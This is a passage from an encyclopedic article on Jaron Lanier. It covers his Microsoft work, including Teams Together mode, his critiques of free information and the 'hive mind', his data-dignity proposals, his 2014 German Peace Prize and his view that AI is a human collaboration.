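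The profile does not describe his duties. The papers on his home page suggest wide freedom, since they range from virtual reality to matrix models in theoretical physics.

Lanier's part in Kinect, Microsoft's best-known 3D hardware, is poorly documented. Released in 2010, Kinect was a camera that let people control Xbox games by moving their bodies, much as VPL's DataSuit had turned body movements into computer input. The Lifeboat Foundation says in a biography of Lanier that he contributed to Kinect, but gives no details. Microsoft's profile and the biography on his website don't mention Kinect, so he may have advised the project without designing any particular part.

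Lanier's research is better documented during the years of HoloLens, Microsoft's headset for adding 3D images to the user's real surroundings. Microsoft calls this technology mixed reality, and its profile of Lanier says he "probably coined" that term too. His home page lists a paper on illusions in which VR users report taking on another identity and behave as if they had, and another on Rocketbox, a free library of human figures with movable skeletons for VR researchers. Neither paper shows that he helped design HoloLens.

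### Together mode

Lanier's part in Together mode, a layout for video meetings in Microsoft Teams, is much clearer. He sometimes played in the band of a late-night television host. Law (2026) identifies the host as Stephen Colbert in *Microsoft Is Retiring Teams Together Mode*. In spring 2020, the pandemic left Colbert telling jokes to a camera at home without an audience. Lanier asked Microsoft's engineers whether they could give Colbert a virtual one.

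In 2018 David Zhao, Henrik Turbell and Walid Boumerdassi had already worked on a prize-winning prototype for an internal competition. It cut callers out of their backgrounds and put them together in one scene. In 2020 the three men adapted it over a weekend. Software on Microsoft's cloud computers separated each participant from the background and combined everyone into a single picture. Microsoft's designers added the seats and scenery, and the company released the feature that July. Axios' *Microsoft's plan to make video calls less miserable* (2020) called Lanier "one of the key collaborators", which fits this record better than calling him the sole inventor.

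Microsoft credits Lanier with insisting that everyone in Together mode appear mirrored. The mirroring addresses the problem that had drawn him to tele-immersion. A webcam and a screen cannot occupy the same spot, so people on a video call never quite look each other in the eye. Tele-immersion dealt with this by measuring each person in 3D and redrawing the scene for each viewer. Together mode used a simpler illusion. Lanier (2020), in *How to get the most from Together mode*, explained that participants seem to be looking at the whole group in one big mirror, and that people are bad at judging where somebody in a mirror is looking. The errors in eye contact remain but become hard to notice. He had already suggested a virtual mirror in 2001, in response to tele-immersion users who felt too exposed.

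The shared seating was meant to help people tell whom a glance or gesture was for. In a grid, the software may put the same colleague at the top left of one person's screen and the bottom right of another's, so a turned head doesn't show whom someone is looking at. Together mode gave everyone the same picture, with each person in a fixed seat. If someone leaned towards a neighbour, everyone could see it. Mirroring the picture also made it easier to reach in the right direction to "tap" that neighbour on the shoulder.

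Lanier advised against using Together mode for meetings built around slides or a physical whiteboard, and said it worked best with up to 49 people who kept their cameras still. He also warned that anyone who left the call might come back in a different seat and disorient the others.

Microsoft tested the idea in June 2020 by recording the brain activity of people who switched between Together mode and a grid. Microsoft's *The future of work* (2020) reported that their brains exerted less effort in Together mode, and suggested that the feature might reduce meeting fatigue. The evidence is weak because Microsoft published the result on the day it launched the product, and did not give the number of participants or the size of the difference. *AllTogether Effect of Avatars in Mixed Modality Conferencing Environments* (Panda, 2022) still said only that Together mode had the "potential" to make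 colleagues feel more present to each other.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) later tested a similar layout on another platform. *The Configuration of Space* describes four half-hour video calls with 34 students. Two groups shared personal experiences of the pandemic and two debated compulsory internships. For each task, one group used a grid and the other sat in a picture of a classroom. In interviews, the classroom debaters said that fixed seats helped them keep track of people, while some in the grid lost track of who was on which side. But the classroom placed the two teams opposite each other and the grid mixed them at random, so grouping people by team in the grid might have helped just as much.

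The students who shared their experiences in the classroom layout were also more aware of themselves. Boumerdassi had found the opposite in Together mode, saying in Microsoft's *Video fatigue and a late-night host with no audience* that he forgot he was in the picture. Chen and colleagues had only one group for each combination of task and layout, so they could not separate the effect of the layout from differences between the groups. They did not measure fatigue, so Microsoft's main claim still lacks independent support.

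In 2026 Microsoft announced that it would retire Together mode that June. Microsoft said Teams had accumulated several competing layouts, according to the notice reproduced in ElevenForum's *Goodbye Together mode, hello simplified meeting layouts in Microsoft Teams*. An improved version of the grid replaced Together mode.

### Independence from Microsoft

Lanier's books criticise large technology companies, and he works for one, Microsoft. Readers could object that this gives him a reason to go easy on his employer. His main target is the business of collecting data about people to sell advertising, which matters much more to Google and Facebook than to Microsoft, so his criticism falls mostly on Microsoft's competitors.

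Lanier replied on his website that *You Are Not a Gadget* was his personal opinion and that nobody at Microsoft read it before he gave it to the publisher. The book expanded essays that were already well known, and he had finished it before he knew how closely he would work with the company. He also doubted that any other major technology company would tolerate someone like him. Microsoft appears relaxed about his views, since its own profile of him highlights his criticism of the "advertising business model".

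This answer is a good one for the first book, although he already had the looser post at Live Labs when he wrote it. It is less complete for his later books, which he wrote as a Microsoft scientist, because an author can have an interest in his employer's success even if the company doesn't read his manuscripts.

Under his usual arrangement with Microsoft, Lanier speaks only for himself. His biography in Tablet, for instance, gives his Microsoft title and adds that he "does not speak for the company". Together mode was an exception. He promoted it on Microsoft's blog, told readers that most users reported less meeting fatigue, and closed by speaking for "the many people at Microsoft" who had worked on it.

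## Essays, books and the German Peace Prize

Lanier's criticism of internet companies began with a change in his own views. In the 1990s he told musicians and writers that free copying would help them. By 2007 he had decided that this was wrong, and much of his writing since then is about who should pay whom for information.

### From free music to paid content

Lanier wrote a manifesto called "Piracy Is Your Friend" in 1999. A New York Times article that makes the same case is probably a version of it. Linux Today's *NY Times: Making an Ally of Piracy* quotes the article as calling piracy a phony issue that record labels were using to cheat artists. The article also argues that listeners had always heard music free on the radio before they bought it, and that a student who spent thousands of dollars on equipment to get free songs was a business opportunity. Lanier also defended the file-sharing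 service Napster against the courts in *A Love Song for Napster* (2001). He expected musicians to make up the lost income in other ways, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2010).

He withdrew the argument in *Pay Me for My Content*, which the New York Times published on 20 November 2007, during a strike by Hollywood screenwriters. He wrote that opportunities for writers and artists had shrunk after a decade of the web, and that the big companies collected material from unpaid users and sold advertising to other users. He said that "increasingly even Apple and Microsoft" did this, and disclosed his own Microsoft post. He argued that information was free online because engineers had designed the system that way, so they could design one in which people paid. He pointed out that people already bought virtual clothes in the online world Second Life, whose maker he advised.

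Techdirt's *Can Silicon Valley Repeal The Laws Of Economics?* replied that design had little to do with it. Competition pushes the price of a digital copy towards zero, so producers give copies away to sell something else, as musicians do with concerts. Techdirt's other example was newspapers dropping their charges for online readers, but The New York Times began charging again in 2011, and many others followed. Their success shows that well-known publishers can sell information online, but Lanier wanted a system in which anyone could.

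### Why software would stop the machines

Lanier had already fallen out with many of his colleagues over artificial intelligence. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the website Edge, he attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism", including the ideas that people are only patterns of information and that subjective experience doesn't matter. The most dramatic belief was that computers would soon become intelligent enough to master matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

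His main objection was that software was too bad for this to happen. Computers became about twice as fast for the same price every year and a half, but programs did not improve at anything like that rate. Lanier gave several reasons:

- Software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a whole program.
- Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work of solving it.
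- Large programs fill up with old code, and programmers spend more and more effort making the pieces fit together.
- Some parts of a computer improve faster than others. In 1990 his laptop took an hour to index its files. In 2000 a much faster one took all night, partly because disks had grown faster than the connections to them.

A computer that designed its own successor would need software that nobody knew how to write. Lanier also doubted that such software would evolve by itself, because the parts of a system that change fast can't change much. Germs quickly adapt to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to become owls. He predicted a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone worked on keeping bad software running. He thought bad software was humanity's best insurance, since it would keep near-immortality and designer plagues expensive.

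The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the main people Lanier had criticized, replied in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge. He agreed with Lanier about subjective experience but not about the future of computers.

Lanier's forecast about programming has failed. By late 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lanier had qualified the forecast by writing that faster hardware would not overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and training very large neural networks on human writing and code was such an achievement.

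The essay also discusses Alan Turing's proposed test, which a computer passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Lanier pointed out that a computer could also pass, whatever the quality of its software, because the human had become less intelligent. He gave the example of Americans who try to improve their credit ratings, which simple programs calculate, by borrowing money they don't need.

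### Wikipedia and the "hive mind"

Lanier thought people were lowering their standards for crowds in the same way. *Digital Maoism* (2006) begins with his own Wikipedia entry, which called him a film director. He wrote that he had made one experimental short film and that whenever he corrected the entry, somebody changed it back within a day. The editors had some grounds for calling him a director, since Lanier's website says he directed the film *Muzork* for the broadcaster ARTE in 1994.

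Lanier objected more to the belief that a collective is all-wise than to Wikipedia itself. He argued that readers learn a great deal from knowing who wrote something and where, and that anonymous editing removes this information. He thought websites that ranked other websites' links made the problem worse. On 27 May 2006 he looked at Popurls, which gathered the choices of several such sites, and found that it gave a student's record for eating ice cream at least as much prominence as a serious earthquake in Java.

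Lanier accepted that crowds can be clever. For example, when students guess how many jellybeans are in a jar, their average is usually very close. He thought a crowd was reliable when it did not set its own question, when a simple result such as a number could show how good the answer was, and when individuals controlled the quality of its information. He thought crowds did badly when the answer depended on taste and judgement.

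Edge published a set of replies to Lanier's essay "Digital Maoism". Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales denied having any special faith in collectives and said individuals wrote the articles using their own judgement. The researchers Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg pointed to the "talk pages" where editors argue over an article in public. The internet scholar Clay Shirky called the hive mind a catchphrase. He described Wikipedia as an engaged community with a growing set of ways to regulate itself, according to the extract in the Institute for the Future of the Book's *shirky (and others) respond to lanier's "digital maoism"*.

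These replies deal well with the charge that Wikipedia is a mob. Lanier himself had noticed that it now limited how often one person could delete another's text, and he wanted more such limits. The replies do less to answer his complaint about style, because a reader who studies the talk page still does not hear one author's voice in the article.

*You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) combined this argument with the one about money. According to Scientific American's *The Wisdom of the Hive*, Lanier thought most writers, illustrators and musicians had become worse off in the 17 years since the web became popular, and that the rest of the middle class would too. He also rejected the defence that copying a song leaves the original untouched. He argued that someone who hacks into a bank and adds money to an account also takes nothing from any particular person, but undermines the scarcity on which the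 economy depends.

### Siren Servers and a translator's sentence

*Who Owns the Future?* (2013) turned these complaints into an economic theory and a plan. Lanier uses the term "Siren Server" for a firm that grows rich by gathering data from people it does not pay. He took the name from the Sirens of the *Odyssey*, who lured sailors with their song, because these firms lure users with free or cheap services. More users make the service more useful and bring in more data, which attracts more users, until a few firms dominate. Dice's *An Internet Pioneer Is Worried About the Future* (2013) lists Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Instagram among his examples.

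Lanier wrote in *Who Owns the Future?* that "free" information was sustainable for society only while most of the economy was based on other things. As manufacturing, transport and health care became automated, more of their value would also come from data. If nobody paid for the data, the people who supplied it would lose their incomes.

Lanier's plan had two main parts, the first of which was the two-way link. An ordinary web link leads from one page to another without notifying the second page's author. Ted Nelson, who began designing a digital network in 1960, wanted links that worked in both directions, so that a copied passage always led back to its source. Lanier thought the web had needlessly discarded this information. Bookforum's *Data Mined* quotes his view that Facebook and similar networks exist partly to recover the lost connections.

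The second part was a system of small automatic payments. According to a review reposted in *enjoy rules* (2013), people would earn money when others watched their videos or a company used their data, and would pay when they read or watched something themselves. The historian George Dyson noted that Google already had software that could auction single words to advertisers, and that similar methods could reward the people who wrote them.

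Machine translation was Lanier's favourite example. Suppose a freelance translator puts a Spanish hotel's website into English, including the sentence "The kitchen closes at ten." Under the present system:

1. The hotel pays the translator once and publishes both versions.
2. A technology company copies the pages and matches each Spanish sentence with its English version.
3. Its software learns from this pair and millions of others which English words usually correspond to which Spanish ones.
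4. A tourist types in a similar sentence and gets a free translation. The company profits from advertising or from the tourist's data, and the translator gets nothing.

Under Lanier's scheme, the same sentence would have a different history:

1. The matched pair keeps a link to the translator.
2. When the tourist asks for a translation, the software estimates how much each stored example contributed to the answer.
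3. The tourist pays a small fee. The company keeps some of it for running the service and divides the rest among the contributors.
4. The translator can see that someone has used the sentence, and earns a little more each time it happens.

Lanier argued that translation software only appears to work by itself, and that its skill comes from people whose work is left out of the accounts. In an interview quoted in *What Turned Jaron Lanier Against the Web?*, he said that taking the value of their work "off the books" shrinks the economy. He was harsher in *The Myth Of AI*, where he compared the translators to workers who build pyramids for a god but in fact enrich an elite.

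### Objections, and the later work with Glen Weyl

The payments could be too small to matter. Suppose the tourist pays one cent, all of it goes to the contributors, and the hotel sentence accounts for a thousandth of the answer. A million such requests would earn the translator $10. Popular contributors would earn much more, so the scheme might reproduce the unequal incomes it was meant to correct.

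Paying people for their data would also be expensive to administer, because somebody has to record where each piece came from, work out its influence and settle the payments. Users would give up free services, and those who read much but contribute little would lose money overall. Lanier conceded in 2007 that "affordable" is much harder to achieve than "free". A record of who made and used everything would also threaten privacy. Lanier later accepted some exceptions for this reason, but thought that knowing where information came from usually does more good than strict privacy.

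In the book's best-known statistic, Lanier compared Kodak, which employed more than 140,000 people and was worth $28 billion at its height, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. *Why the Castles of Silicon Valley are Built out of Sand* uses the comparison to argue that free services destroy the industries they replace. But Kodak made film, paper and cameras, while Instagram relied on phones and servers made by other companies' workers. Kodak had also cut most of those jobs before Instagram opened in 2010. Lanier answered that Instagram's value came from its millions of users, whom it did not pay. That is a good argument about who deserves the money, but it does not show that Instagram eliminated Kodak's jobs.

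Techdirt's *Jaron Lanier And Gobbledygook Economics* accused Lanier of "flat-out wrongness" after Wired published an extract from the book. Techdirt had earlier written about musicians who give away recordings to attract people to their concerts, which also counts against his plan. Lanier had once expected musicians to support themselves in such ways, but he told the journalist Eric Allen Been in 2013 that "empirical results" had changed his mind.

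His later work deals mainly with the problem of tiny payments. "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society", which he and the economist Glen Weyl published in Harvard Business Review in 2018, proposes that people receive credit and payment for the data that digital services and AI systems use. This idea is now usually called data dignity. Groups similar to trade unions, called mediators of individual data, would bargain for their members. For example, a translators' group could negotiate one fee with a technology company and divide it among its members, so nobody would have to collect payments of thousandths of a cent.

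By 2023 Lanier thought a first version of data dignity might credit only the few people who had most influenced a result. This would be cheaper but would give up part of the 2013 promise, since the hotel's translator might never qualify alone. He doubted that data dignity could ever support a whole society, but he still preferred it to a universal basic income, which he thought would make everyone dependent on whoever controlled the payments.

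### A memoir, social media and a missing book

*Dawn of the New Everything* (2017) is a memoir of Lanier's childhood and the VPL years, interspersed with dozens of definitions of virtual reality. In the more direct *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), he argues that social networks earn money by changing users' behaviour for paying customers, and that this makes people cruder, less empathetic and more tribal. He blames the business model more than the technology.

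Some bibliographies list an earlier book, *Information Is an Alienated Experience* (2006). It was probably never published, since his website describes *You Are Not a Gadget* as his first book. The website does include a German collection of essays, *Wenn Träume erwachsen werden* (2015).

### The 2014 Peace Prize

The German Publishers and Booksellers Association awarded Lanier the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 2014. The jury honoured him as a pioneer of the digital world who had recognised the risks it posed to people's freedom to shape their own lives. It read *Who Owns the Future?* as a call to be vigilant against surveillance and abuse, and praised his demand that individuals' creative work online should keep its economic value.

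Lanier received the German Peace Prize in St Paul's Church in Frankfurt on 12 October 2014, at the end of the city's book fair. Martin Schulz, then President of the European Parliament, gave the speech in his honour. In his own speech, Lanier argued that peace in a high-tech world would need a new kind of humanism, based on the belief that people are special and more than machines or algorithms. He admitted that nobody could prove this belief, but defended it as a practical faith that would lead to a fairer economy and more accountable technology.

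The engineering society IEEE gave Lanier a lifetime career award in 2009 for his work on virtual reality, and Time magazine named him one of the world's 100 most influential people in 2010. *Who Owns the Future?* won Harvard's Goldsmith Book Prize in 2014.

### "There Is No A.I."

Lanier applied this humanism to chatbots in *There Is No A.I.* (The New Yorker, 2023). He described a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, as something like Wikipedia with much more data, "mashed together using statistics". He saw AI as a form of collaboration among the people whose text and pictures it combines. He accepted that people could use it badly enough to cause human extinction, but thought they would manage it better if they treated it as a tool rather than a creature.

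The essay's practical proposal is again data dignity. Engineers cannot easily identify a model's goals, but Lanier hoped they could trace which human examples had most influenced an answer. If a chatbot became manipulative, its makers might find that it had drawn on a particular soap opera or piece of fan fiction, and could then change the data. If a model made a cartoon of talking cats in the style of an oil painting, the painters and voice actors whose work had most influenced it might receive credit and payment. He admitted that this would be technically difficult.

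Lanier repeated the argument in 2026 in a lecture, reported in Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), and on Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast StarTalk. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) summarises the podcast. Lanier said that data comes from people, not from angels, and that highly paid young engineers find it easy to believe they are making God. He admitted that he had been much the same at 20. He was amused that chatbots had been trained on enough writing about data dignity to produce fluent defences of it.

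Lanier's warning about addictive chatbots is known only at second hand. 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告* (2026), a Taiwanese article of 2 November, summarises foreign press reports without naming the original interview. According to this account, Lanier said AI companies were repeating the mistakes of social media and were "addicted to addiction". He questioned treating chatbots as a new species and urged the industry to explore non-addictive versions. This extends the argument of *Ten Arguments* to chatbots.

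A strong objection to Lanier's view of AI is that a system can have an ability even if that ability came from people. People also learn their language and most of their ideas from others, yet nobody concludes that a person is merely a collaboration. The comparison with Wikipedia also doesn't explain how AI systems can solve problems that none of the people in their training data had solved. Some critics go further and believe that AI systems have minds. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins decided in May 2026 that the chatbot Claude was conscious, a conclusion Gleick rejects.

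Lanier's title makes a stronger claim than his argument needs. In the essay itself, he said that nobody can be sure whether those who expect a deeper intelligence are wrong, and that people may choose how to classify the software. He took a similar position in 2000, when he called his refusal to extend empathy to computers ultimately a matter of faith. The case for paying the translator does not depend on how people classify the software, because the translator did the work whether or not the machine has a mind.
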